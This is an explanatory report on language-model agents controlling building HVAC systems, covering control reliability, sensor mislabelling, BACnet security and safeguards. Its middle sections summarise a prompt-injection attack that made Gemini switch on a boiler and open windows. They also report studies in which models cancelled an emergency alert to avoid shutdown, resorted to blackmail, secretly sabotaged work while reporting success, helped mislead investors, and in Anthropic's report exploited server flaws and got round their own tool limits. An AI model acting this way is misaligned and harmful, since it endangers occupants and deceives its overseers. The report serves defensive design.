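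Engineers can also use a language model during setup and then remove it. In *AutoControl*, one language model agent reads a standard description of the building's equipment, and another writes the code for an ordinary proportional–integral controller. Neubauer and colleagues report that these controllers performed comparably in simulation. The finished controller runs without the language model, so an engineer can test it before use, and it will respond the same way every time. However, any mistake in the code will remain until someone finds it.

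### What average scores hide

The randomness in a language model's answers can make its commands inconsistent. Before the Yokohama trial, Sawada and colleagues gave GPT-4 the temperatures of four imaginary rooms and asked how much cooling each one needed. Only about 30% of its attempts ranked the rooms consistently. Partly for this reason, the trial used the most common of ten answers.

Better design can reduce this variation. Bhatt and colleagues ran the Arizona test for June five times with the same model and settings. ThermoLLM used an average of 305 kilowatt-hours a week, with a standard deviation of 0.3. DARLIN averaged 335, with a standard deviation of 36, so a single run could have looked excellent or poor by chance. DARLIN asks the model to summarise research literature at every step, and Bhatt and colleagues attribute its inconsistent results to changes in those summaries.

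Hosted models can also change after testing, because providers sometimes update them without notice. A building owner who approves a system in January may be running a different model by March, and the January test results may no longer apply.

A language model can diagnose a fault correctly for the wrong reasons. Neubauer and colleagues describe a version of GPT-3.5 given extra training to diagnose faults in air-handling units. The training raised its accuracy on a standard test from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but it could still explain the cause of a fault incorrectly. For example, a model might correctly report a stuck damper but base the diagnosis on a sensor that the damper doesn't affect. The diagnosis would be scored as correct, but the model might miss the same fault in a building where that sensor behaved differently. The GPT-3.5 system worked on air-handling units it hadn't encountered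 before, but it needed separate training for chillers and VAV boxes.

Shioda and colleagues changed one command in the simulator, such as the fan speed, and tested whether each model could predict which way temperature or carbon dioxide would move over the next five minutes. Without time to reason, GPT-5 was right in 37% to 98% of cases, depending on the command and the quantity being predicted. GPT-5 had controlled the same system well when it had more time to reason, so good overall control does not prove that a model can predict the effect of each command.

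The small model's accuracy was at most 2% without reasoning and 42% to 60% with it. At one point, its written reasoning included a statement that it had no model of how the system would respond, followed by "We'll assume it's okay."

Explanations are more dangerous when they sound confident. A model might raise the supply-air setpoint and justify this by saying the meeting room can still get more airflow, when its damper is already fully open. An operator who doesn't check the damper has no reason to doubt the explanation. Neubauer and colleagues warn that such errors are hard to detect without expert knowledge, and energy and comfort scores don't measure them. Language models also often leave out information that influenced their answers, so even a sensible explanation may not describe how the model reached its decision. Shioda and colleagues therefore advise against using a model's explanation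 as a safety check.

The newer systems were fast enough for supervisory control. ThermoLLM took about 4 seconds per request and made a decision every 15 minutes. In Demirel and colleagues' study, which used a decision every 5 minutes, the language models took 1 to 3.3 seconds, compared with 14 milliseconds for reinforcement learning alone.

An average delay doesn't show what happens when the connection fails, and simulations test this poorly. Bhatt and colleagues report no failed requests in seven runs, each simulating one week. But a simulated week requires only 672 decisions, which take about 45 minutes at 4 seconds per request. The seven runs therefore tested the connection for roughly five hours, while a real building would depend on it all year.

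## What can lead an agent to issue a wrong or harmful command?

An agent can issue a wrong command because it misreads the building, because an attacker steers it through text it reads, or because it departs from its instructions without being attacked. The same command, such as a supply-air setpoint of 10 °C, could come from a mislabelled sensor, a malicious message or a model that has departed from its task, and better equipment records would help only with the first. Neubauer and colleagues therefore want every installation to log the model's prompts, retrieved documents, outputs and any manual overrides, so that an engineer can work out afterwards what happened.

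Misreading is probably the most common cause. It needs no attacker and no unusual situation, only the poor records that many buildings already have.

### Misreading the building

Installers and manufacturers name points however they like. *Brick-DICL* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon that uses language models to translate these names into Brick, the standard vocabulary that the Hong Kong department also used. Brick has 936 classes, and some are easy to confuse. The paper's example is a choice between sensors for discharge air, supply air and return air. "Discharge" and "supply" often mean the same air, so mixing them up usually does no harm. Return air is the air coming back from the rooms, and mistaking it for supply air can do considerable harm.

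The air-handling unit from the earlier example serves a floor of offices and a meeting room for 20 people. Suppose the installer labelled two of its temperature sensors AHU1-TA and AHU1-TB and left no key. TA measures the supply air, which is at 13 °C, and TB measures the return air, which is at 22 °C. The meeting room has just filled up and feels warm, so an operator asks the agent to deal with it, and the agent mistakes TB for the supply-air sensor.

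The supply air is at its setpoint of 13 °C, but to the agent it appears nine degrees too warm. Lowering the setpoint is a reasonable response to a unit that isn't cooling enough, so the agent writes 10 °C. The local loop then opens the cooling valve and brings the supply air down to 10 °C. The meeting room cools, but it would have done so anyway once its own damper had opened further.

This overcools a nearly empty office on the same unit. Its box was running at 32% of maximum flow to hold 21 °C. With the colder air it needs only 23%, but the box has a 30% minimum to keep fresh air coming in, so the room drops to about 18.5 °C (ignoring heat through the walls, and assuming the box has no heater). TB has barely moved, because most of the rooms are still near 21 °C. The agent takes TB for the supply air temperature, so it concludes that the supply air is almost as warm as before, and the obvious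 next step is to lower the setpoint again. A limit on the setpoint would eventually stop this, but it might well allow 10 °C.

Two checks would have exposed the mistake. One is the position of the cooling valve, which was only half open. If the supply air had really been nine degrees too warm, the local loop would have opened the valve fully. An engineer can also change the setpoint by one degree and see which sensor's reading changes, because the supply air temperature responds within minutes and the return air temperature hardly at all.

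Qian and colleagues reduce such errors by having several language models label each point and sending disagreements to a person. Their strictest rule flags a point if the models differ at any stage, while looser rules accept some overlap between the models' three best answers. An owner can therefore reduce risk by choosing a stricter rule, which gives people more points to check. But agreement is weak evidence for a label like TB, because the name doesn't show what the point is. The right answer is "unknown", but models that learned from similar text may all make the same guess.

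Even a correct label doesn't show how the equipment is connected. An agent that doesn't know which box serves which room may cool the wrong room. According to *Automated Brick Schema Knowledge Graph Completion Across Buildings* (2026), people still work out these links by hand for every new building. Neubauer and colleagues report that automated methods get complex spatial relationships only partly right and recommend that a person validate the result.

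Language models in general tend to guess, and they state a guess as confidently as a well-founded answer. Giving the model the right documents helps. Neubauer and colleagues describe a chiller maintenance assistant that sorts passages from manuals by relevance before it answers. It produced 31.2% fewer hallucinations than a standard system that looks up documents, so more than two-thirds remained. Such assistants also fail when the manuals are incomplete or out of date, which is likely in a building that has been refitted several times. The agent may then give a wrong answer and cite a real manual for it.

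A correctly labeled sensor can also give a wrong reading. If the supply-air setpoint is 13 °C and the sensor reads two degrees high, the local controller cools the air to 11 °C. The agent sees a reading of 13 °C, which matches the setpoint, so the control appears accurate.

Carbon dioxide sensors deserve particular attention because their errors affect how much fresh air a room gets. Suppose a sensor reads 300 parts per million (ppm) too low. In a crowded meeting room at 1,100 ppm, it shows 800, and an agent told to save energy closes the outdoor-air damper a little more. The fault is easy to spot at night, when the level in the empty room falls towards the outdoor level of just over 400 ppm and the sensor shows an impossible reading of just over 100. Ordinary software can check for this every night and withhold the agent's control of the damper if the sensor fails the check.

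Language models can help find bad sensors. In one test that Neubauer and colleagues review, researchers added an error to a sensor in a real laboratory HVAC system. An agent using GPT-4o corrected for it, and the typical error of the system's digital twin fell from 1.04 °C to 0.30 °C. The agent could compare the readings with a model of the equipment, which many buildings lack.

An agent can also misread a building's data when it analyses them with code it has written. The agent may compare the wrong periods or misjudge how long a room takes to respond to a valve. The code runs without an error, and Neubauer and colleagues warn that the mistake may stay hidden until conditions change, for instance when a mild autumn turns cold. Models may also misdiagnose heat pumps. None of the 66 studies in the review covers heat pump faults, and researchers train and test diagnostic models mostly on cooling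 equipment. In winter, a heat pump periodically runs in reverse to melt frost off its outdoor coil. A model trained mainly on chillers could classify this as a fault and switch the heating off, so an engineer should check such a diagnosis before anyone acts on it.

### Being steered by text

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the operator's request and the results of each tool call as one stream of text. Developers train models to give these sources different weight, but there is no hard boundary between them like the one between a program and the data it processes. Prompt injection occurs when a model reads material containing text that it wrongly treats as instructions.

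An agent can mistake text it reads for a command, even when nobody intends harm. For example, a work order might tell technicians to leave a fan off until Friday during a repair. An agent that finds the order in the archive months later might switch the fan off. An attacker can exploit the same weakness without an account on the building automation system if they can put text where the agent will read it.

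A building agent has good reasons to read a lot of text, much of it from people who have no authority over the equipment.

| Text | Why an agent reads it | Who can usually write it | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant messages | To find comfort complaints | Tenants, and often anyone with the email address | Convert to a form with fixed choices |
| Work orders | To learn what is under repair | Staff and contractors | Pass on the equipment and status, and leave notes to people |
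| Manuals | To look up operating limits | Manufacturers, and whoever uploads files | Keep an approved library with a named owner |
| Point names and descriptions | To find the right point | Installers, over many years | Review once, then lock the list |
| Alarm messages | To sort real alarms from noise | Whoever configured the device | Use alarm codes instead of the wording |
| Room bookings | To predict how many people will come | Anyone who can send an invitation | Pass on only the room, time and headcount |

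Point descriptions are free text that somebody typed, and an agent may read hundreds of them before every decision. They are easy to overlook because they look like part of the equipment.

The best-known demonstration with physical equipment took place in an apartment. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested three versions of Google's Gemini assistant on their own accounts and demonstrated 14 attack scenarios. Text written to steer the assistant arrived in ordinary emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and took effect when the user asked the assistant about them. Several scenarios affected only data, for example by deleting calendar events. In others, the assistant switched on a connected boiler and opened connected windows.

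The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. This figure doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Each rating combines how bad the outcome would be with how easy the attack is. On their scale, switching on a boiler has a "moderate" impact and opening a window a "severe" one, because a burglar might come in. An attack with moderate impact still rates as high if it is likely enough, so many of the high ratings may reflect how little skill the attacks needed more than how much harm they could do. The scale also describes one user at home. An equivalent command in an office tower would reach hundreds of people, but it would have to get past equipment controls that an apartment doesn't have.

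Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025, six months before the findings became widely known. Google added filters that look for injected instructions, handled web links more strictly, and began asking users to confirm sensitive actions. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reports that these actions include controlling devices. The researchers lowered their ratings to between very low and medium to account for such defences. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had recorded them on video. It still treated the problem as a high priority.

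Each of these defences has limits in a building. A filter can miss unfamiliar wording. Confirmation works well at home, where the person who asked the question is holding the phone and knows whether they wanted the windows open. But a facilities operator who approves 50 setpoint changes a day may approve the next one out of habit. Some buildings with the strongest reasons to install an agent also have no operator.

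The more dependable approach is to use separate components to read untrusted text and to control the building. One model reads a tenant's message but has no tools. It can only fill in a form with a room from the building's list, "too warm" or "too cold", and a time. Ordinary software rejects anything else. A separate agent or a simple rule receives the form, but not the message, and decides whether to change a setpoint.

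A dishonest tenant can still claim that a warm room is cold, though the room's sensor may show otherwise. The false claim can cause at most a small change in that one room, which the tenant could also make with a wall thermostat. A message can no longer lead to a command for a fan on another floor, because the form has no field for such a command.

Some requests don't fit the form, such as one to keep the air off in one office on Tuesday because a contractor will have the ceiling open, and a person has to handle them. Language models are good at reading messy requests like these, so some owners will want the agent to see the full text. In that case, the software can remove the agent's write tools for the rest of the session as soon as the agent opens an untrusted document, so that it can recommend a change but not make one.

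Recent designs also put protection outside the model, where injected text can't reach it. For process plants, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the model proposes a recovery action and a separate validator, based on fixed rules or a simulation, checks it before any equipment moves. Neubauer and colleagues call for hard-coded limits outside the language model in every HVAC installation. These checks depend only on the command, not the reason for it, so they work equally well against injected commands and honest mistakes. They can't detect a harmful command that looks normal, so owners still need to control what the agent reads.

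### Acting outside instructions when nobody is attacking

An agent can also issue a harmful command without any attacker being involved, when training has left the model with a slightly wrong goal and the model acts on it in a situation its developers didn't foresee. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "agentic insider threat" and treats it as a separate problem, since most security methods start by identifying the attacker. The survey argues that no test before deployment can detect this threat. That follows from its definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly whenever someone evaluates them. Real models have sometimes misbehaved in tests, and most of what researchers know about the problem comes from those cases.

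The test closest to building safety is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published on 20 June 2025 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The study put models from several companies into fictional workplaces where their goals or continued operation were threatened. According to Fox 5 NY's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, Anthropic released its method so that others could repeat the work.

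The legal research group LawAI describes a scenario in which a model monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it judged unimportant. The executive in charge of shutting the model down became trapped in a server room with little oxygen left, and an automatic alert to the emergency services had to pass through the model. Some leading models cancelled the alert, which would remove the threat of shutdown but probably kill the executive.

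One simulation is limited evidence for LawAI's conclusion that models had almost no firm limits when their own survival or goals were at stake. The developer and blogger Simon Willison rightly called the scenario "particularly contrived". No real person was in danger, and the researchers had arranged the facts so that a single action would serve the model's interests but lead to someone's death. The result doesn't show how often an agent would suppress a real alarm in a building. The models tested are also well over a year old.

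One part of the scenario is quite realistic, however. Companies already use agents to sort alarms, as Honeywell does at Nvidia's headquarters, and an agent that can dismiss an alarm has the same power as the model in the test. A misread sensor or an injected message could lead it to misuse that power just as easily as a wrong goal could. A simple defence, whichever model the owner buys, is to send emergency alerts straight to the people who respond to them, with a copy to the agent.

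#### Training that reduced the behaviour

Anthropic has since traced much of its own models' misbehaviour to a gap in their training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that almost all of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. This was enough for chatbots but not for agents, which matters to anyone who connects a chat model to equipment. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools did not help with the requests.

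Most of their experiments used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs across three test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the model resisted, the rate fell to about 3%. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked as well with a small fraction of the text, and brought the rate to roughly zero.

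The advice conversations looked nothing like the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations. Training on cases that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A perfect score on a well-known safety test may therefore be a poor guide to how a vendor's agent will behave in a plant room.

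Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. They suspect the new name detached the model from the character its safety training had shaped. Vendors of building software commonly sell other companies' models under their own product names. Newer models may not have this weakness, but a vendor can easily check by running its safety tests under the name customers will see.

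#### What newer models still do

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests but also describes new failures in simulations with more recent models. In one simulation, the agent worked for a fictional AI laboratory and had objected to an experiment that its team then decided to run. The researchers ran this simulation 20 times with each of 12 models.

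Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs. In 11 of those it did so secretly, for example by reporting that a run had succeeded after undermining it. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Models much more often stopped or changed the work without permission and then told the team. Most did this in at least a quarter of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it in 13 of 20.

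Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario until they found failures, so these rates don't describe everyday use. In 12 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also included a remark that the situation might be a test. But 20 runs are too few to show that a model is safe, because one that never interfered secretly in 20 runs could still do so about 16% of the time.

In a building, an agent might disagree with an order to cut outdoor air, leave the damper where it was and report the job done. Keeping the air on might be the better decision, but an operator who believes the damper has closed will base later decisions on that false belief. Separate software can catch this by reading the damper's position from the equipment and comparing it with both the order and the agent's report.

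An agent can also be too obedient. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors. It sent out a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and deleted the record of a suspicious payment to the founder, although it refused a later request to falsify board minutes. A building manager might similarly ask an agent to remove a week of high carbon dioxide readings before an inspection. Owners can prevent that by keeping the original records where neither the manager nor the agent can alter them.

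#### Unintended actions on real systems

All of these examples are simulations, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on other organisations' real websites and servers during testing and internal work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. One form it submitted went to a police department and contained an invented tip.

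Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report does not give the number of incidents or how many runs the company examined. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can work out how often an agent does this. The "4" in the headline counts categories of behaviour, and the number of cases could be much higher.

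The cases matter for buildings because they involved ordinary obstacles. No one had threatened to replace the model or given it a secret goal. An agent that can't write to a point should stop and tell the operator, but the cases show that a capable model may look for another route instead. A prompt instruction to stay within certain points is therefore weak protection, and the agent's account should have no permission to write to anything else.

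Anthropic found most of the cases only after it began reviewing old transcripts in July 2026. It has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring software reliably catches such actions. According to the company, that software blocked every case in the report. Building owners can similarly test a new agent on a copy of the BAS that has no connection to the real equipment, and review its complete logs, including those from runs that seemed to go well.

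## Why do building controllers obey almost any command?

Most building controllers accept any correctly formed command from any device that can reach them, because the engineers who designed their protocols expected only the building's own equipment to share the wiring. If an agent writes a supply-air setpoint of 10 °C, the air-handling unit's controller typically doesn't check who sent the value or whether the sender is allowed to change it. It rejects an extreme value only if someone has programmed a limit.

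Most buildings lack two protections that BACnet now offers. A newer form of the protocol lets devices check that a sender belongs on the network, and since November 2024 the standard has also included a way to check the sender's permissions.

### Protocols for closed networks

Much building equipment still uses protocols from the last century. Morales-Gonzalez, Harper and colleagues, in *On Building Automation Systems and Attacks*, date Modbus to 1979, LonWorks to 1988, BACnet to 1995 and KNX to 1999. Modbus began in factories and is now common in power meters, while KNX often runs lights and blinds, particularly in Europe. LonWorks originally depended on a special chip. According to Claroty's *Examining the Legacy BMS LonTalk Protocol*, that chip officially reached end of life in 2025, though software versions continue. BACnet is the most common of the four, with market share estimates ranging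 from 60% in Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues' survey to 77% from BACnet's own trade association.

The designers had good reasons to leave security out. A thermostat from one maker had to work with a damper from another as soon as an installer connected them, and small controllers had little processing power to spare for cryptography. The wiring also stayed inside the building, so anyone who wanted to send a false command first had to get into a plant room, where they could turn a valve by hand just as easily.

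*BACnet Wide Area Network Security Threat Assessment* (Holmberg, 2003), a report for NIST, found that most building systems were still "secure due to isolation". They also held little that a thief would want, such as credit card numbers. But owners had begun to link their buildings over office networks and the internet, and Holmberg concluded that BACnet needed authentication, authorisation and encryption. The report lists human error as a threat, along with hackers and disgruntled employees.

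BACnet had an optional security clause, but no available product implemented it, and researchers had shown that its 56-bit keys could be broken in about a day. In *BACnet Secure Connect*, a paper from the BACnet committee's IT working group, Fisher, Isler and Osborne (2019) admit that earlier attempts at security diverged from mainstream IT and struggled to gain acceptance. By then, buildings worldwide contained more than 25 million BACnet devices.

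### Authentication, encryption and authorisation

Authentication proves who sent a message, so a controller could distinguish a setpoint sent by the supervisory server from one sent by a contractor's laptop. Encryption stops others on the network from reading the message, and modern methods also detect whether anyone has altered it on the way. Authorisation determines what each sender may do, for example by allowing the server but not a room sensor to change a setpoint.

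Classic BACnet lacks all three, apart from optional passwords for a few functions such as restarting a device. Chipkin's *What BACnet Secure Connect Is*, a software supplier's guide, lists no authentication and no encryption for BACnet/IP, the version that runs over ordinary computer networks. The standard long left authorisation to manufacturers, who could, for example, give a controller a list of approved devices or sell a router that filters messages (ASHRAE, 2024, an addendum to the standard). The priority array ranks competing commands but doesn't check who sent them.

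The other protocols are little better. In a survey of published attacks on seven building protocols (the four above and the wireless EnOcean, ZigBee and Z-Wave), Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues found that researchers had eavesdropped on all seven, because the traffic is typically unencrypted. The survey shows what is possible in a laboratory or a test building, not how often such attacks happen. Some protocols now have optional secure versions, but Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues found little research on how well these work.

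Authentication and encryption do little to limit an agent that the owner has installed, because the agent has valid credentials. If a mislabelled sensor leads the agent to change a setpoint to 10 °C, the command still comes from an approved machine and nobody has tampered with it. Of the three protections, only authorisation could block the command, and only if the owner had denied the agent permission to change that setpoint.

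### Flaws in the products

Many products also contain ordinary software flaws, which an owner can't fix by adding a password. In *BACnet or “BADnet”?*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested 15 BACnet and five KNX products from manufacturers including Siemens, Honeywell and Johnson Controls. They found 26 previously unknown flaws, 18 in the BACnet products and eight in the KNX ones. Manufacturers have confirmed 24 of them.

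The products mishandled values that the standards leave undefined. The KNX devices had passed the protocol's certification tests, but those tests check only clearly defined values, so certification doesn't show that a device can handle unexpected input. In a real building, the flaws could crash the management software or disable a router, which might delay a gas or smoke alert. The flaws were found in laboratory tests that affected no occupied building. Owners can protect themselves by installing the manufacturers' updates and making sure that no emergency alert depends on a single BAS router.

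One of the test systems used BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC), the newer, encrypted form of the protocol. Zhang and colleagues still crashed its management software, without a valid certificate, by sending faulty messages from the older wiring. Encryption protects a message in transit but doesn't make it safe to process. A site that mixes old and new equipment therefore also needs a filter where the two networks meet and locked panels over the old wiring.

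In April 2026, the security company Claroty published weaknesses in the standard that carries LonTalk, the LonWorks protocol, over IP networks. The main concern is the gateways that connect different protocols. One gateway may handle LonTalk, BACnet and Modbus, so an attacker who takes it over can affect equipment on all three (Mitchell, 2026, *Claroty flags IP flaws in building management systems*).

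This standard includes a way to authenticate messages, but Claroty's *The Risky Road Bringing Building Management Systems Online* reports that many devices on the internet had it switched off or still used the default key. Owners can fix this by switching authentication on, choosing their own key and taking the gateway off the public internet. Later that month, IT Brief New Zealand's *Claroty finds flaws in EnOcean SmartServer IoT platform* (2026) reported two further flaws that could give an attacker control of one such gateway. The flaws affect version 4.60.009 and earlier, so owners need a later version.

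Supervisory servers have flaws too. CISA's *Automated Logic WebCTRL Premium Server* (2026), an advisory on a widely used building server, warns that attackers could read, intercept or modify its communications. An agent that took its data from a compromised server could make sensible decisions based on false temperatures. CISA recommends keeping such servers off exposed networks. An agent's software can also compare important readings with a second source.

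### How many systems can outsiders reach?

For a 2025 report, Claroty analysed more than 467,000 building management devices in 529 organisations. It found that 75% of the organisations had devices with known exploited vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers have already used somewhere. In 69% of the organisations, the flaws included some used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a system and demand payment. In 51%, affected devices were also insecurely connected to the internet.

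These are percentages of organisations, and an organisation counts even if only one of its devices is affected. The average organisation in the sample had about 880 devices. If every organisation had that many and the flaws were spread at random, the 75% figure would require only about one device in 640 to be affected. Claroty sells protection for these systems, so it benefits from alarming numbers.

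Newer, simpler counts measure how many devices anyone can find on the internet. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts about 134,000 exposed industrial control systems worldwide in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 2024. Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026) reports a flat count. Both counts include factories and utilities as well as buildings. An earlier Censys study, which appears in Cloud Security Alliance's *Research Report*, found more than 40,000 such devices in the United States, over half of them using building protocols.

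Counts of exposed BACnet systems alone depend heavily on the method. DIVD, a Dutch group of volunteer security researchers, searched a public index of internet devices in 2022 and found 29,736 exposed BACnet systems, according to its *Exposed BACnet Devices*. DIVD found 12,572 vulnerable systems in its own scan and warned the people responsible for them.

*An Invisible Attack Surface*, a study by the security vendor TrendAI, found 6,300 exposed devices "near" US data centres, 58% of them using BACnet and 23% using the protocol of Honeywell's Niagara framework. The locations are unreliable because they show where an internet provider registered an address, not where the device is. All 6,300 devices appear at just 82 places, with 925 at a single point. The study is therefore stronger evidence that building protocols dominate this kind of exposure than that data centres are at particular risk.

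Researchers often can't warn the owner of an exposed device. Censys found about 70% of the exposed systems on consumer and mobile networks, where public records usually name only the telecoms company. A contractor may have installed a mobile modem for remote maintenance years ago and never recorded it. In July 2026, after attacks on water systems, CISA warned that routine security scans can miss such modems. An owner should look for modems in the plant rooms before assuming the BAS is isolated.

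### Two attacks and their consequences

In January 2024, in freezing weather, a cyberattack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, cut off heating to more than 600 apartment blocks. Restoring the heating took almost two days, according to the security company Dragos. The heating company's controllers used Modbus. Dragos found that they were not adequately separated from the rest of the network, so better separation might have prevented the attack or limited its effects.

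The other case was a lockout in 2021. Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues report that hundreds of a German engineering company's building control devices were locked, and people had to operate the system by hand. Press reports at the time identified the equipment as KNX. Installers can prevent this kind of lockout if they set the KNX devices' configuration password themselves and store it safely.

Neither attack involved an AI agent, but an agent connected to similar controllers could send them harmful commands without breaking in, because the owner has already given it access.

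### What a BACnet/SC certificate proves

Under BACnet/SC, each device holds a digital certificate, which works somewhat like a signed identity card, and a private key that it never shares. When two devices connect, each presents its certificate, proves that it holds the matching key, and checks that the site's own certificate authority signed the other's certificate. If these checks succeed, the devices open an encrypted connection. Messages normally travel through a central hub, with a second hub in reserve.

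A laptop plugged into the network can't join without a certificate. This is a large improvement, but a certificate proves only that a device belongs on the network. *How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC* (2026) points out that it doesn't determine what the device may do there. ASHRAE's addendum states that devices on a plain BACnet/SC network "all have equal authority", so a room sensor with a valid certificate could change a chiller's setpoint.

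The hub also decrypts each message before forwarding it, so an attacker who controlled the hub could read or change commands. Owners need to update and monitor hubs, and devices that support direct connections can send critical commands without going through the hub.

### Permissions in the newer standard

ASHRAE's addendum, approved in November 2024, adds the missing authorisation. ASHRAE SSPC 135's *Addendum 135-2020cp Now Published* (2024) identifies it as revision 29 of the protocol, a useful number to look for in a product's documentation. The addendum puts each device's permanent identification number in its certificate. This prevents the impersonation possible on first-generation BACnet/SC networks, where a compromised device can pass itself off as another.

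The owner then writes policies. A policy names the sender, the devices it may command, the period when the policy is valid, how the sender must prove its identity and what it may do. The standard permissions include:

- "view", to read private data;
- "adjust", to change setpoints;
- "control", to send running commands to equipment;
- "override", for example to take a point out of service;
- "config", to change configuration and programs.

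Reading public data, such as ordinary sensor values, needs no permission.

A central server can deliver a policy in a signed token, which the sender attaches to its command. This suits temporary access, such as a technician's visit. An administrator can instead store the policy in the controller, which also works for older senders that can't handle tokens. In ASHRAE's example, a VAV box that an attacker has taken over could still send false information to its air-handling unit, but it could no longer write to other equipment as if it were the operator's workstation.

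An owner could use the same method to give an agent "view" and "adjust" permissions on one air-handling unit and nothing else. This works only if the agent has its own identity on the network. Many agents will probably send commands through the supervisory server, and the controller would then apply the server's much broader permissions.

Even a well-written policy leaves two gaps. First, each standard permission allows a kind of operation across a whole device, so an agent that may adjust one setpoint in a controller may adjust the others too. Manufacturers can define narrower permissions, but owners can't count on a device having them. Second, the standard permissions don't limit the values an agent may set, so an agent allowed to set the supply air to 13 °C may also set it to 10 °C.

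| Protection | Classic BACnet | BACnet/SC | BACnet/SC with authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of who sent a command | None | Sender belongs to the network | Sender is a particular device |
| Encryption on the network | None | Yes, but hubs can read messages | Yes, but hubs can read messages |
| Limits on what a sender may do | None | None | By device and kind of operation |
| Check that a value is safe | None | None | None |

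The new parts of the standard are still changing. A June list of corrections from ASHRAE (2026) includes fixes to the data formats for authentication and authorisation. A buyer should ask whether a product supports authorisation specifically, because "supports BACnet/SC" may mean that it supports only certificates and encryption.

### Why old buildings change slowly

Airports and universities are increasingly adopting BACnet/SC, according to *Bac…net to the Future!* (Sinclair, 2025), which names certificates and older equipment as the main challenges. Zhang and colleagues point out that most systems elsewhere still lack the full secure set-up. These systems' field devices often stay in ceilings and on roofs for decades.

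Certificates expire and have to be renewed. There is no standard lifetime, but IT departments at high-security sites are likely to insist on a year or less. Staff at a building with 500 controllers would then have to renew about two certificates every working day, unless software does it. Automatic renewal is harder where the equipment comes from several makers, because most update tools work with only one maker's devices. The BACnet standard now defines a common method, but it is less widespread than those tools.

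Cancelling a certificate is even harder, because BACnet networks typically have no online check for cancelled certificates. If someone steals one controller from a network of 500 devices, the recommended response is to replace the certificate that the whole network trusts and issue new ones to the other 499. Someone also has to be responsible for this work, and in many buildings the controls staff know little about certificates and the IT staff know little about BACnet.

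Owners don't have to replace everything at once. Fisher and colleagues describe an existing building that adds a single router with BACnet/SC. The facility manager's outside connection is encrypted up to the router, which passes commands on to the old network in ordinary BACnet. This is a sensible first step because it protects the part of the route that crosses the internet. But the old controllers still can't check who sent a command, and the field wiring is still open to anyone who can physically reach it.

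A vendor can truthfully advertise that its agent connects over BACnet/SC even if the controllers it commands have no security, so the buyer needs to ask where the protected connection ends.

Networks that mix old and new devices can also weaken the new permissions. If a message passes through an older hub or router, the receiving device may get the command without proof of who sent it. A newer controller can be set to reject such commands, but the owner may then have to replace the old router before legitimate commands can get through, and may be tempted to choose a looser policy.

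### Dividing the network

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts and allowing only approved traffic between them. It works with old controllers, so it is the best place to start in most buildings. Course notes from LMU (2026) recommend a dedicated network for building equipment with a firewall around it, separate segments for HVAC, access control and fire systems, and a log of every write command. DIVD (2022) advises owners to let only the building management system reach the controllers and to have outside contractors connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that requires a login.

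For an agent, this could mean running on a server in its own network segment, behind a firewall that allows connections only to the command gateway. The gateway can reach the air-handling unit but has no route to the door controllers. If a malicious message caused the agent to send an unlock command, the command could not reach the door controllers.

Segmentation has to match the actual wiring. A forgotten modem or a multi-protocol gateway can connect two segments that look separate on the plans. Within each segment, the old devices still accept each other's commands. A simple firewall that allows the agent's setpoint changes will allow 10 °C as well as 13 °C. Some routers can inspect BACnet messages more closely, but someone still has to decide which values are acceptable for each point.

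### Where the limits have to go

The building network doesn't limit what an installed agent does, so the owner has to set limits elsewhere. The owner can restrict the agent's account and have a command gateway check each value before it reaches the network. If both fail, the equipment's own limits and interlocks have to hold.

The gateway helps only if the agent has no other route to the equipment. If the agent's server can also send BACnet commands directly, an old controller will accept them just as it accepts the gateway's. The gateway should hold the BACnet connection and certificate, and the agent should have neither. An installer can check this before the agent goes live by disconnecting the gateway and trying to change a harmless test point from the agent's server. If the value changes, the agent has another route, which the installer needs to find and close.

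## What physical harm can a wrong command do, and which interlocks and defaults prevent it?

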